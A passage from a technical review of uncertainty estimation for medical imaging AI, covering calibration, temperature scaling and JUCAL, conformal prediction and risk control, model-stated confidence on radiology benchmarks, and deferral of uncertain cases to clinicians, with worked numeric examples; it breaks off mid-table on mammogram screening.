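The same networks usually estimate both the data part and the model part of the uncertainty, so an error in the networks affects both. A network that hasn't learned the true relation for an unfamiliar scan can't reliably estimate the noise level there either. Kirchhof and colleagues point out that softmax probabilities tend to become flatter on unfamiliar images, which raises the data part even though the cause is a lack of training data. The variance output also includes error caused by bias, and dropout and SWAG sample networks that differ little, as described earlier.

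The entropy formulas themselves can make the data part and the model part rise and fall together, even if the networks' scores vary by the same amount everywhere. Suppose two networks' scores for a mutation differ by one unit. If the scores are −0.5 and 0.5, the probabilities are 38% and 62%, the data part is 0.96 bits and the model part is 0.044 bits. If the scores are 3.5 and 4.5, the probabilities are 97% and 99%, the data part is 0.14 bits and the model part is 0.003 bits. The model part is about 14 times as large in the first, more ambiguous case, although the scores differ by the same amount in both.

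A large data part can also limit the model part. With two categories, the total can't exceed 1 bit, so a data part of 0.9 bits leaves at most 0.1 bits for the model part, however unfamiliar the scan is.

**Loss of diversity in large networks.** *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* tests the idea that a large network behaves like an average of smaller ones. One experiment combined 24 networks trained on small photographs into groups and counted each group's average as one prediction. Larger groups disagreed less with each other, and their disagreement was less useful for detecting unfamiliar images. Making the networks wider also reduced disagreement on images of handwritten digits, with no loss of accuracy. But detection improved slightly in that case, so less disagreement doesn't always make the uncertainty estimate less useful.

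The same paper describes an attempt to recover the lost diversity by splitting one trained network into ten parts, each of which can classify digits on its own. The parts disagreed almost as much as ten separately trained networks. But their combined uncertainty was a worse indicator of unfamiliar images than the original network's ordinary softmax output. Results on larger image networks were mixed. Christensen and colleagues suggest trying this technique in segmentation.

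The problem also occurs with data other than images. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) examines networks for data made up of linked points, such as sensors along roads. Separately trained networks made almost the same predictions, even on shifted data where their errors grew. On one dataset, a Gaussian process with much more model uncertainty gave better probabilities, so the networks' agreement was not justified.

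### Training the two parts separately

If shared training is the problem, one remedy is to give each part its own output and training target. Mukherjee, Kloft and colleagues (2026) do this for text in *Structural Separation of Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty across Supervised Latent Variable Models*. They freeze a language model and add two small heads that share no weights. One head learns to predict how much human annotators disagree. If three of five annotators call a restaurant review positive about the food and two are undecided, the head's target for that review is the entropy of a 60–40 split, 0.97 bits. The other head learns to predict the size of the model's error, and its prediction is used as the model part.

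When standard methods were used on five text datasets, the data and model parts of the uncertainty had a rank correlation of 0.75 to 0.84. Separate heads reduced this to 0.05 to 0.08 without lowering accuracy. The data part also correlated more strongly with human or documented ambiguity, at 0.42 to 0.74 compared with 0.17 to 0.41 for the standard methods. The model part was slightly better at predicting errors.

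The correlation between the parts is very low partly because the training penalized correlation. In 24 runs on one dataset without the penalty, the correlation was 0.12 to 0.23. A lower correlation may not be better, either. In the benchmark by Wizgall and colleagues, the true correlation was 0.42, so a method that forces it to zero may remove a real connection.

The target for the model part also includes uncertainty from the data. If an answer is a coin toss, a perfect prediction of 50% is still off by 0.5 every time, so the head learns to output an error that no amount of training data would remove. On a set of questions with known ambiguity, the method was right 83% of the time when only the data part was high, but 76% of the time when both parts were low. We would expect questions with low uncertainty in both parts to be easier.

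Medical use would require several expert labels per image, which the lung and throat datasets have but most datasets lack. A companion paper, *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic-Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026), found that the data part of the uncertainty followed human disagreement only where the training set included labels for that disagreement. The idea is promising for segmentation datasets with several outlines per scan, but nobody has shown that the heads remain reliable on scans from an unfamiliar machine.

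### Finding the cause of a high value

A high data part means that, on average, each network spreads its probability over a wide range of answers. An ambiguous scan can cause this, but so can a bias that all the networks share or an input unlike the training data. To tell these causes apart, a hospital could ask several radiologists to outline a sample of the affected cases. If they disagree, the uncertainty probably does come from the scans, and a better measurement may help. If they agree, the scans contain enough information for a human reader, and the problem more likely lies in the network or its training set.

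For sharpened images, a second, sharper scan of some of the same patients is a better check than a panel of readers.

A high model part shows that the networks disagree. That is a good reason to distrust the prediction, but it doesn't show which data would help. One way to find out is to retrain the ensemble twice, once with 100 extra scans from the usual source and once with 100 extra scans like the difficult ones. The two ensembles can then be compared on difficult cases that weren't used to train either one. The comparison should include errors as well as disagreement, because retrained networks can agree more and still be wrong.

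If only the second set of scans helps, the uncertainty is probably mechanism-reducible, and collecting more routine scans would be a waste. Finding no improvement from the routine scans is weaker evidence than finding one, because they may help too slowly for the effect to show after 100 cases. Young's formal test has the same limitation. It can prove that the usual data help if model uncertainty clearly falls, but a flat curve doesn't rule out that they eventually will.

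A low model part is the hardest result to interpret, because the scan may be familiar, the networks may share a bias, or they may be too similar to disagree. A distance-based detector is an easy additional check, but it can miss unusual combinations of ordinary features, as it did with the distance-matched wines. Labelled cases from the hospital's own scanner are a better test because they directly show how often the networks agree on a wrong answer.

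## Checking the estimates against errors and correcting them

Labelled cases also allow two checks on an uncertainty estimate, whatever caused the uncertainty. The estimate is calibrated if its probabilities match how often the answers are correct, so that about 80% of the answers given with 80% confidence are right. It ranks cases well if the more uncertain answers are wrong more often. A network can pass either check and fail the other. Poor calibration is easier to fix, because rescaling the probabilities often corrects it, while poor ranking usually requires a different model or measure of uncertainty.

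### Calibration, ranking and scoring rules

Suppose a network classifies 100 scans with three levels of confidence:

| Confidence | Scans | Correct | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20 | 13 | 65% | 5 points |
| 80% | 30 | 21 | 70% | 10 points |
| 95% | 50 | 43 | 86% | 9 points |

The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, in which each group b, or bin, counts in proportion to its number of cases n_b out of N:

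ECE = Σ (n_b / N) · |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here it is 0.2 × 5 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.5 × 9 = 8.5 percentage points. Real confidences vary continuously, so researchers have to choose how to group them into bins, and the result depends somewhat on that choice.

A small test set inflates the ECE. If a network has a 60% chance of being right on each of 20 scans, luck alone typically moves the observed accuracy about 9 points away from 60%. On a test of this size, even a perfectly calibrated network would have an ECE of nearly 5 points on average. Only the gap at 95% confidence, which is about three times its standard error, is good evidence of overconfidence. Accuracy and other performance scores also need enough test cases. In *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis*, André, Heitz and colleagues (2026) studied 24 imaging tasks and found that a reliable confidence interval around a score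 can take from a few dozen cases to several thousand. Scores that weight every category equally needed more cases than scores that weight every case equally.

The same confidences can be used to flag answers for checking. Flagging the 20 scans at 60% confidence catches 7 of the 23 errors (30%), but also flags 13 of the 77 correct answers (17%). Flagging the 80% group as well catches 70% of the errors and flags 44% of the correct answers. The error-detection ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve plots the share of errors flagged against the share of correct answers flagged for every confidence cut-off. The area under it, the AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen error has a lower confidence than a randomly chosen correct answer, with ties counting as half. Here it is 64%, compared with 50% for guessing. The glioma study's 78% for wrongly graded tumours is also an error-detection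 AUROC.

A proper scoring rule combines both properties in one number. It is a loss whose average is lowest when the network gives the true probability. One example is the Brier score, (p − y)², where p is the confidence and y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. For an answer with a 70% chance of being right, the expected score is 0.21 at p = 70% and 0.25 at p = 90%. The absolute error |p − y| is not proper, because its expected value for the same answer falls from 0.42 at p = 70% to 0.30 at p = 100%, so minimising it makes the network overconfident. The negative log-likelihood, the usual training loss, is proper.

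The next table applies the three measures to the network above and to three altered versions of it:

| Version | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 8.5 points | 64% | 0.176 |
| Every confidence 30 points lower | 23.5 points | 64% | 0.227 |
| 77% confidence for every scan | 0 | 50% | 0.177 |
| Confidences of 65%, 70% and 86% | 0 | 64% | 0.169 |

Lowering every confidence by 30 points ruins the calibration but doesn't change the ranking. Giving every scan a confidence of 77%, the network's overall accuracy, makes the calibration perfect, but equal confidences can't rank the scans. That version has almost the same Brier score as the original, so the original's overconfidence worsens its score by nearly as much as its ranking improves it. The last version keeps the ranking and corrects the probabilities. Its ECE of 0 is too optimistic, though, because the corrected values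 come from the same 100 scans used to test them.

For quantities such as volume, the counterpart of calibration is coverage, the share of true values that fall inside the stated intervals. Coverage must be judged together with width, since a wide enough interval covers everything. A proper scoring rule for 90% intervals adds the width to 20 times the distance by which the true value falls outside, so lower scores are better. Suppose three methods estimate the volumes of 20 tumours. Intervals 10 ml wide that miss two tumours by 1 ml each have an average score of 10 + 20 × 2/20 = 12. Intervals 6 ml wide that miss four tumours by 3 ml each score 6 + 20 × 12/20 = 18. Intervals 40 ml wide that miss none score 40, so the 10 ml intervals are the best of the three.

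### Passing one check and failing another

In *Multimodal Posterior Sampling-based Uncertainty in PD-L1 Segmentation from H&E Images*, Kinakh, Rios-Muñoz and Muñoz-Barrutia (2025) trained a network to find PD-L1, a protein doctors use to help decide who should receive immunotherapy, on ordinary stained slides of lung cancer. They saved the network's weights at several points during training, combined the predictions from these saved versions, and measured how uncertain the result was. On 218 test images, the error rate rose with the uncertainty, but in the middle and upper range the uncertainty was higher than the error rate. The average gap, calculated like the ECE, was 0.109 for the standard deviation of the predictions and 0.114 for their entropy.

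Kinakh and colleagues interpret the gap as poor calibration. Some of it may come from the comparison, because neither a standard deviation nor an entropy is an error rate. For example, predictions of 70% that are right 70% of the time are perfectly calibrated. Their error rate is 0.30, but their entropy is 0.61 with natural logarithms, so they would appear to overstate the risk by 0.31. Comparing the predicted probabilities with the accuracy avoids this problem.

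The opposite mistake is to trust a model because it makes few confident errors, when it may rarely be confident at all. *RadRef* (2026) compares models that estimate whether a finding is present on an image, and counts an estimate as confident if it is at least 75% or at most 25%. RadVLM-7B had no confident false negatives and was the best at separating present findings from absent ones, with an AUROC of 0.88, but it was confident about only 6.5% of the findings. MedGemma-27B was confident about 55%, with an AUROC of 0.82 and a confident false-negative rate of 17.5%. RadVLM-7B ranks findings well but is rarely confident, which suggests that rescaling its probabilities could make it more useful. The reference answers came from radiologists' written reports, so if a radiologist overlooked a finding, a model that detected it would be marked wrong.

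### How background pixels flatter segmentation

In segmentation, nearly all pixels are easy background, so an average over the whole image can look good even when the uncertainty estimates for the harder pixels are bad. Suppose a network labels 9,800 background pixels correctly with full confidence. It labels another 200 pixels along a lesion's border with 90% confidence, but only 120 of those labels are right. Confidence exceeds accuracy by 30 points at the border, but the ECE over the whole image is only 0.02 × 30 = 0.6 points.

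The AUROC is just as misleading. All the border pixels have the same confidence, so nothing distinguishes the 80 wrong ones from the 120 right ones. But every wrong pixel has a lower confidence than every background pixel, which gives

AUROC = (9,800 + 0.5 × 120) / 9,920 = 99.4%

Within the border it is 50%, no better than guessing.

This affects how the SegWithU results should be read. On the brain scans, the method had a 99.5% chance of ranking a wrong voxel as more uncertain than a correct one, although its outlines had a Dice score of only 0.63. Comparisons between methods on the same images are still informative, but the background makes the differences in score smaller. In the example, a method that sorted the border pixels perfectly would gain only 0.6 points. It is more revealing to score only the pixels near the border, or to test whether the uncertainty of a whole scan predicts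 a poor outline.

### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling, the repair mentioned earlier, divides all of a network's scores z by one number T before the softmax:

p = softmax(z / T)

The computer picks the T that gives the lowest negative log-likelihood on held-out cases. With two categories, a score difference of 4 corresponds to 98% confidence. If such answers are right only 88% of the time, T = 2 corrects the confidence by halving the difference to 2, which corresponds to 88%. The same T lowers a confidence of 90% to 75%. The most probable category stays the same, and with two categories so does the ranking of the cases by probability.

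For an ensemble, one can apply a temperature to each network before averaging their probabilities, or to the average. Heiss, Lambrecht and colleagues (2026) point out in *JUCAL* that a single temperature fails if data uncertainty and model uncertainty are wrong in opposite directions. For example, an ensemble with too much regularisation usually overestimates data uncertainty and underestimates model uncertainty. A higher temperature then makes it even less confident on familiar cases, and a lower one makes it more overconfident on unfamiliar ones.

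JUCAL, short for joint uncertainty calibration, therefore uses two constants. If z_m is the score from network m and z̄ is the average over the networks, the new score is

z_m′ = [z̄ + c₂ (z_m − z̄)] / c₁

The constant c₁ works like a temperature and mainly adjusts the data part of the uncertainty. The constant c₂ scales the disagreement between the networks, which is the model part. The method tries many pairs of values and keeps the pair with the lowest negative log-likelihood on held-out cases. It needs only the networks' outputs, so it also works on an ensemble that can't be retrained.

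The following example uses two networks, c₁ = 0.8 and c₂ = 3:

| Scan | Score differences from the two networks | Average probability before | Average probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 1.9 and 2.1 | 88% | 92% |
| Unfamiliar | 1.0 and 3.0 | 84% | 61% |

The networks nearly agree about the familiar scan, so stretching their disagreement has little effect, and c₁ makes the prediction more confident. For the unfamiliar scan, the stretched scores favour opposite answers, and the average probability falls to 61%. A single temperature could not raise the probability for the familiar scan and lower it for the unfamiliar one.

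In Heiss and colleagues' tests on text classification, JUCAL reduced the negative log-likelihood by up to 15% compared with existing calibration methods, and five networks with JUCAL sometimes did better than 50 with temperature scaling. Medical images are a harder test. Rescaling only the model part of the uncertainty did not help in Christensen and colleagues' segmentation experiments, although they did not adjust the two parts jointly as JUCAL does. JUCAL also can't create disagreement between networks. If they all give the same wrong output on an unfamiliar scan, z_m − z̄ is zero and c₂ has no effect.

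### Conformal prediction, step by step

Temperature scaling and JUCAL come with no guarantee. Conformal prediction uses held-out cases to build intervals or sets that contain the truth at a chosen average rate, however poor the network is. If α is the acceptable share of misses, the common "split" version works as follows:

1. Hold out n labelled cases that played no part in training.
2. Give each of them a score that is larger for a worse prediction, such as the absolute error |y − μ|.
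3. Sort the scores and take the ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉-th smallest, where the brackets mean rounding up. Call it q.
4. For a new case, include every answer whose score would be at most q. With absolute errors, this is the interval from μ − q to μ + q.

Suppose the target is 90% and there are 19 held-out tumours with known volumes. Then (19 + 1) × 0.9 = 18, so q is the 18th smallest error. If that error is 6 ml, a tumour with a predicted volume of 30 ml gets the interval from 24 to 36 ml.

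If the new tumour is drawn in the same way as the other 19, its error is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined ranking. In 18 of those places it is no larger than q, which gives the guaranteed 90%. This assumes continuous scores, so that ties do not occur. With fewer than nine held-out cases, the score needed in step 3 would rank above the largest one available, so the interval has to be infinite.

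Using the absolute error as the score gives every patient an interval of the same width. If the network also predicts a standard deviation σ, the score can instead be |y − μ|/σ. With q = 2.1, the interval then extends 2.1σ on either side of the predicted mean μ, so it is wider where the network predicts more noise.

For categories, a simple score is one minus the probability of the correct category. If q = 0.8, the set includes every category with a probability of at least 20%. For a scan with category probabilities of 55%, 30%, 10% and 5%, the set contains the first two categories.

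### How many held-out cases are enough

The 90% is an average over many possible sets of held-out cases. A hospital normally calibrates once, and its actual coverage may be higher or lower. With continuous scores, the coverage for one calibration set follows a Beta distribution. If k is the rank from step 3, its standard deviation is

√[k (n + 1 − k) / ((n + 1)² (n + 2))]

For n = 19 and k = 18, the standard deviation of the coverage is 6.5 percentage points, and about one calibration set in five gives a coverage below 85%. With 999 calibration cases, the standard deviation is 0.9 points.

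In *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications*, Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025) showed this spread on images of colon tissue. They trained a network to recognise nine tissue types and calibrated it repeatedly on different sets of held-out images, aiming for 90% coverage. The average coverage was always above the target, but with ten images per set, 19% of the calibrations had a coverage below 85%. This shortfall disappeared only with 200 images per set. In theory, the share of calibrations below 85% should be almost the same, at 20% with ten images, 11% with 50 and less than 2% with 200.

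The guarantee holds for calibration sets of any size, as is commonly claimed, but Kladny and colleagues object that it applies to a hospital that collects a fresh calibration set before each round of predictions. They point to a lesser-known guarantee for a single calibration set, which is weak unless that set is large.

A hospital with few labelled cases can compensate by taking a higher rank in step 3. *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (2025) proposes a correction of this kind. For example, if the hospital has 22 cases and uses the largest score as q, the chance that the true coverage is below 90% is 0.9²² ≈ 10%. The average coverage rises to 96%, but the intervals become wider.

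### What the guarantee leaves out

Even with thousands of held-out cases, the guarantee holds only on average across patients, and it may fail for some groups. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker, 2025) gives a made-up example in which 95% of patients are white and 5% are black. If the prediction sets contain the right diagnosis for 92% of the white patients and 62% of the black patients, the overall coverage is still 90.5%.

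A real dataset with seven skin conditions showed the same kind of imbalance between diseases. Overall coverage met the target, but the sets contained the right answer more often than the target required for harmless moles, which are common, and not often enough for the other six conditions, including melanoma. A clinic would want higher coverage for those six conditions than for harmless moles.

Calibrating each group separately solves this problem if there are enough cases. Seven conditions and three skin tones make 21 groups. To have 99 cases in each, a hospital would need 2,079 labelled images, and the coverage in each group would still have a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points. Mehrtens and colleagues add that anyone with so many extra images might do better to train the classifier on them.

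They also warn against treating a set with one category as a reliable diagnosis. With two categories, a classifier could return both categories for 90% of patients and only the wrong one for the other 10%. Its coverage would be 90% even though every single-category set would be wrong. In practice, single-category sets are usually more accurate than the rest because the network is more confident about them, but the conformal procedure doesn't control their accuracy. Other methods can guarantee the accuracy of the answers a model keeps, which the risk–coverage curves in the next section measure.

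The sets are also less informative when there are few categories. A set that contains both "benign" and "malignant" doesn't help a doctor choose between them. When Mehrtens and colleagues grouped the seven skin conditions into these two categories, most predictions became uninformative at high coverage targets. A later section covers experiments in which people receive such sets.

### A new hospital or a different mix of patients

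The counting argument fails if new cases differ systematically from the held-out ones. Mehrtens and colleagues tested this with microscope slides from five clinics, training and calibrating networks on three and applying them to the other two. The networks were 97.6% accurate on the familiar clinics, and their coverage met the target there but missed it at the new clinics. Recalibrating on 1,000 images from the new clinics brought coverage back to the target.

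This correction is probably easier in the experiment than in a hospital. The images were small patches cut from the slides, and 1,000 patches can come from a few patients. If the calibration and test patches came from the same slides, the result doesn't show that the coverage would hold for new patients.

A change in the mix of diseases can break the guarantee even if the scanner is the same and each disease looks the same. Suppose the prediction sets contain the right answer for 95% of moles and 70% of melanomas. In a clinic where 80% of the cases are moles and the rest are melanomas, the coverage is 0.8 × 95 + 0.2 × 70 = 90%. In a specialist clinic where 60% are melanomas, it is 80%. Mehrtens and colleagues confirmed that resampling their familiar test images to change the share of tumours was enough to break the guarantee.

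Predicted probabilities also become inaccurate when a disease is more or less common than it was in the calibration data. Suppose a network is calibrated where 20% of patients have a disease, then used in a screening programme where 5% have it. The odds of disease before the scan fall from 0.25 to 0.053, so a predicted probability of 50% should now be 17%. If the hospital knows both rates, it can correct every prediction this way without new labels. Mehrtens and colleagues similarly suggest reweighting the calibration cases to match past patient records.

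No such formula exists for a change of scanner, because it alters the images themselves. Even on one machine, settings can matter. In the accelerated MRI study described earlier, the intervals needed more widening when the machine recorded fewer measurements. The warning map for diffusion MRI also worked with another scanning protocol, but that was a test of ranking, which may stay accurate after a change that makes the estimates poorly calibrated.

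### Conformal risk control for lung nodules

Detecting lung nodules doesn't fit the usual form of conformal prediction, because a scan can contain several nodules and finding most of them is better than finding none. Conformal risk control limits an average loss instead, such as the share of nodules that the system misses. The loss must lie between 0 and 1 and must not rise when the system marks more spots.

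The network gives every suspicious spot a score, and the system marks those above a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more nodules and causes more false alarms. The procedure picks the highest threshold that satisfies

(n × average loss on the held-out scans + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

and that still satisfies it at all lower thresholds. The added 1 allows for the worst case, in which the system misses every nodule on the new scan. With 99 held-out scans and α = 10%, the average share of missed nodules on those scans can be at most 9.1%.

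Hulsman, Comte and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Risk Control for Pulmonary Nodule Detection*, added this procedure to an existing detection network. On nodules that at least three radiologists had marked, the network's sensitivity was competitive with that of individual radiologists, with slightly more false positives. The method suits screening because the people running a programme can decide how many misses they will accept and see how many false positives result. The guarantee also applies to the programme's average, which is what they have to plan for.

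The guarantee still holds only on average over calibration sets, and only if new scans resemble the calibration scans. It also depends on whose labels count as the truth, and Hulsman and colleagues warn about nodules on which radiologists disagree. A threshold that misses at most 10% of the nodules marked by three radiologists may miss far more of those marked by only one, and some of the missed ones may be real.

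### The stated confidence of general-purpose models

Users can ask a general-purpose AI model, which reads text and images, how sure it is. The number it returns is part of the generated text, so nothing ensures that it matches the model's accuracy. In *Error Detection for PET/CT Radiology Reports* (2026), language models looked for contradictions in reports and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. They mostly answered 5, whether or not the prompt asked them to act as a radiologist. A rating that is nearly always the same can't rank cases, even after rescaling.

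*Calibrated Confidence Expression for Radiology Report Generation* (2026) used reinforcement learning to teach a model to state how reliable its radiology reports are. In a test of how well the training generalises, the expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.310 to 0.034, while the quality of the reports stayed about the same. Confidence ratings for individual sentences, which could show a radiologist which ones to check, were harder to calibrate than ratings for whole reports.

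Stated confidence can also work for diagnoses based on written records. In *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* (2026), a system called Decision2Care diagnosed patients from 546 hospital admissions and gave one probability for each final diagnosis. This probability separated right from wrong diagnoses about as well as the agreement between five separate work-ups did, and it cost far less. Only four wrong diagnoses had a confidence of 70% or more. The error rate among confident diagnoses is higher than 4 in 546, because many of the 546 had a confidence below 70%. If half had reached that level, the rate would be about 1.5%. In all four errors, a single imaging report had raised the confidence from between 23% and 47% to between 72% and 85%, so one misleading report can produce a confident mistake.

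The broadest test on images so far is RadLE 2.0, from the CRASH Lab at Ashoka University in India. The first version had 50 difficult cases and measured only accuracy. In *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (November 2025), Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues reported 51% accuracy for Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro, compared with 45% for trainees and 83% for radiologists. The second version, from July 2026, has 200 cases, adds a confidence rating from 0 to 4, and allows "I don't know" as an answer.

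The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong* describes the results for 16 models, ahead of the lab's announced full publication. A highly confident correct answer earns full points, a highly confident wrong answer loses the same number, and "I don't know" scores zero. The radiologists scored 988.7 of 2,000 possible points, and the best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, scored 758. Someone who answered every case with full confidence would get these scores by being right about 75% and 69% of the time.

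The ranking of the models depended on the measure. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest accuracy, close to the radiologists' level, but not the highest confidence-weighted score. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 was best at identifying which cases to hand to a human. Open-weight models and those trained for medicine attempted nearly every case and were often wrong with medium or high confidence. The Decoder reports that the research team believes several models would have scored considerably higher if they had answered "I don't know" more often.

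The main score does not directly measure calibration. If answers with medium confidence gain and lose proportionally fewer points, the best strategy is to claim full confidence whenever the chance of being right is above 50% and to answer "I don't know" whenever it is below. A model would gain nothing by distinguishing a 60% chance from a 95% chance, so the score would not be a proper scoring rule. If the cases are as difficult as those in the first version, a model that is well calibrated on everyday scans could look overconfident here. Before relying on a model's stated confidence, a hospital would have to compare it with the model's errors on the hospital's own cases.

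## Using uncertainty to decide which cases a clinician reads

After checking an uncertainty score against labelled cases, a hospital can use it to divide the work. The model alone decides the cases with low uncertainty, and a clinician reads the rest. Whether this deferral reduces errors depends on how well clinicians do on the cases they receive, which tend to be the hard ones.

### Setting up a deferral rule

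The hospital first needs a score that gives each case one number. Maganti and Gowda (2026), in *A Decision-Aware Evaluation Protocol for Uncertainty in Medical Image Segmentation*, point out that with two categories, entropy, the highest probability and the distance from 50% all rank cases in the same order. For a yes-or-no diagnosis from a single network, these scores therefore select the same cases for review. Selecting different cases requires new information, such as the disagreement between several networks.

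The next step is to set a threshold on held-out cases. If the radiologists have time for 300 of every 1,000 scans, the threshold is the uncertainty score that 30% of the held-out scans exceed. The workload can still exceed this, because a new scanner with noisier images could push half of all scans over the threshold. The alternative is to rank each day's scans and send the most uncertain 30% to radiologists. This makes the workload predictable, but on a day with unusually many uncertain scans, the model decides some cases that would normally go to a radiologist.

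After release, the hospital should track the share of scans the model defers, which requires no labels. It should also have clinicians read a random sample of the scans the model decided alone, because the deferred share won't reveal a model that is confidently wrong on a new kind of scan. Suppose 4.6% of the model's own decisions were wrong during testing. A sample of 200 should then contain about 9 errors, give or take 3. If the error rate doubles, the sample will contain about 18, which is a clear warning. In cancer screening the check takes longer, because a missed tumour may be found only at a later exam.

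### Risk–coverage curves and the reader's own errors

Coverage is the share of cases the model decides alone, and risk is its error rate on those cases. A risk–coverage curve plots risk against coverage for every possible threshold. With a good uncertainty score, risk falls as coverage falls, because the model first defers the cases it is most likely to get wrong. Researchers often summarise the curve by the area under it, and a smaller area is better.

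The risk–coverage curve leaves out the errors that clinicians make on the deferred cases, so it is the same whether deferral lowers or raises the total number of errors. Suppose a model makes 80 errors in 1,000 scans, 48 of them among the 300 most uncertain. Deferring those 300 leaves 32 errors in 700 scans, so the risk falls from 8.0% to 4.6%. If clinicians err on 12% of the 300, they add 36 errors and the total is 68. If they err on 18%, they add 54 and the total is 86, which is more than the 80 errors the model makes alone. The break-even point is a clinician error rate of 16%, or 48 errors in 300 scans.

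A small pilot may not show which side of the break-even point a hospital is on. If clinicians err on 12 of 100 deferred scans, the 95% confidence interval for their error rate runs from about 6% to 18%. With 36 errors on 300 scans, it runs from about 8% to just under 16%.

The next table extends the example to other thresholds, with assumed clinician error rates of 16% on the 100 most uncertain scans, 10% on the next 200, 8% on the next 300 and 5% on the last 400.

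| Scans deferred | Model's errors on the rest | Risk | Clinicians' errors | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 8.0% | 0 | 80 |
| 100 | 56 | 6.2% | 16 | 72 |
| 300 | 32 | 4.6% | 36 | 68 |
| 600 | 12 | 3.0% | 60 | 72 |
| 1,000 | 0 | – | 80 | 80 |

The model and the clinicians would each make 80 errors reading every scan alone, but together they can make as few as 68. Deferring 300 scans at random would leave the total at 80 on average, so the whole gain comes from the uncertainty score. Deferring more than 300 raises the total, because the model errs on only 6.7% of the next 300 scans and the clinicians on 8%. The risk column keeps falling as more scans are deferred, so relying on it alone would wrongly leave the model to decide as few scans as possible.

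For a single case, the best rule goes back to Chow (1970). Maganti and Gowda state it as deferring whenever the model's chance of error exceeds the cost of a review, measured in errors. Since reviewers also make mistakes, the rule becomes

defer if η(x) > h(x) + c

where η(x) is the model's chance of error on case x, h(x) is the clinician's, and c is the cost of the clinician's time. In the table, the first 100 deferrals prevent one error per 12.5 readings and the next 200 prevent one per 50. A hospital short of radiologists might reasonably stop at 100.

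### Ovarian tumours on ultrasound

In *A framework for assessing joint human-AI systems based on uncertainty estimation* (2024), Konuk, Welch and colleagues measured both kinds of error on the same patients. They used ultrasound images of ovarian tumours from 3,652 patients at 20 centres in eight countries, with a tissue examination as the reference for each tumour. About 14 of 66 doctors had assessed each case.

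They propose a joint risk–coverage curve, which adds the doctors' errors on the deferred cases to the model's errors on the rest:

joint risk = model's errors / all cases + doctors' errors / all cases

Both terms are shares of all cases, so they can be added. With 300 scans deferred in the example above, the joint risk is 3.2% + 3.6% = 6.8%. The error rates within each group, 4.6% and 12%, have different denominators, so their sum of 16.6% is meaningless.

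The doctors made more errors on the cases that the model was less certain about, so their average error rate over all patients would understate their error rate on deferred cases. But their error rate rose less steeply than the model's, so they still made fewer errors than the model on the least certain cases. Combining the two could therefore beat either alone, and at the best threshold it did so with all seven kinds of network that the researchers tried.

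Konuk and colleagues also measured F1, which combines the share of real cancers found with the share of positive calls that are correct. On images from ultrasound machines absent from the training set, the doctors and model together had an F1 about 4% higher than either alone, with doctors reading only a quarter of the cases. They describe this as a 75% saving in the doctors' time, but uncertain cases may take longer to read than average ones, so the real saving could be smaller.

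The best share of cases to defer varied a lot. On patients from familiar hospitals, F1 peaked with 5% of cases deferred for one method and 40% for another. On new hospitals and machines, the model lost its advantage over the doctors, and the best results required more deferral. A threshold chosen on validation data from the old hospitals may therefore fail in a new one, so Konuk and colleagues recommend first collecting data from the new hospital.

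The usual measures were a poor guide to which method would work best with doctors. At familiar hospitals, a jointly trained ensemble called SVGD was the best at separating its right answers from its wrong ones, with an error-detection AUROC of 80%, while an ordinary softmax network was the worst at 73%. Yet the softmax network did slightly better when combined with doctors, with a joint F1 of 0.79 compared with 0.78 for SVGD, averaged over coverages from 50% to 100%. This is probably because the softmax network was more accurate to begin with, so it made fewer errors for doctors to catch. At the two new hospitals, a standard deep ensemble had a small lead.

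These results are probably somewhat optimistic. For each network, the researchers report the certainty measure that gave the lowest joint risk at any threshold, and they compare the systems at their best coverage. With only 278 patients in the main test set, part of the combined system's lead over the doctors alone and the model alone may come from choosing the measure and coverage after seeing the results. The study also used assessments the doctors had already made, so it can't show how doctors would read cases they knew were difficult.

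### Mammograms that the model reads alone

Breast screening is the most studied use of deferral. In the Netherlands, two radiologists read each mammogram and decide whether to recall the woman for further tests. Most of these women don't have cancer, so much of the radiologists' work is confirming that normal exams are normal.

Christian Leibig and colleagues used nearly 1.2 million mammograms from eight German screening sites in an early large test. Their "decision referral" approach leaves the cases the software classifies with high confidence to the software and sends the rest to a radiologist. According to AuntMinnie's *Radiologists and AI*, the software alone performed worse than the radiologists, but the combination had higher sensitivity and specificity than either and could reduce the workload by up to 70%.

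*Estimating deep learning model uncertainty of breast lesion classification*, by Verboom, Kroes and colleagues, compared two uncertainty scores for the same purpose. The group's larger study, published in the journal *Radiology* in August 2025, compared eight. It used about 41,500 exams of 15,500 women in Utrecht, with 332 cancers found at screening and 34 found between screenings, according to the Radiological Society of North America's press release *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025).

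The model finds suspicious regions in a mammogram, estimates how likely each is to be malignant, and combines these estimates into a malignancy score from 1 to 100 for the exam. Each of the eight uncertainty scores is calculated either from dropout sampling or directly from the model's probabilities, and covers either the most suspicious region or all of them. Two radiologists read the exam if its uncertainty is above a threshold. Otherwise, whether the woman is recalled depends only on the malignancy score.

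The researchers set both thresholds on half of the women and tested them on the other half. They looked for the smallest reading workload that found at least as many cancers as double reading, without more recalls. Three of the eight scores made a useful division possible. The best was the entropy of the average malignancy probability for the most suspicious region. The summary *AI Guided Hybrid Reading Maintains Mammography Accuracy* reports that the simpler scores did at least as well as those that required more computation. It also gives the results for other ways of sharing the work, here per 1,000 exams:

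| Strategy | Exams that radiologists read | Women recalled | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double reading of every exam | 1,000 | 23.9 | 6.7 |
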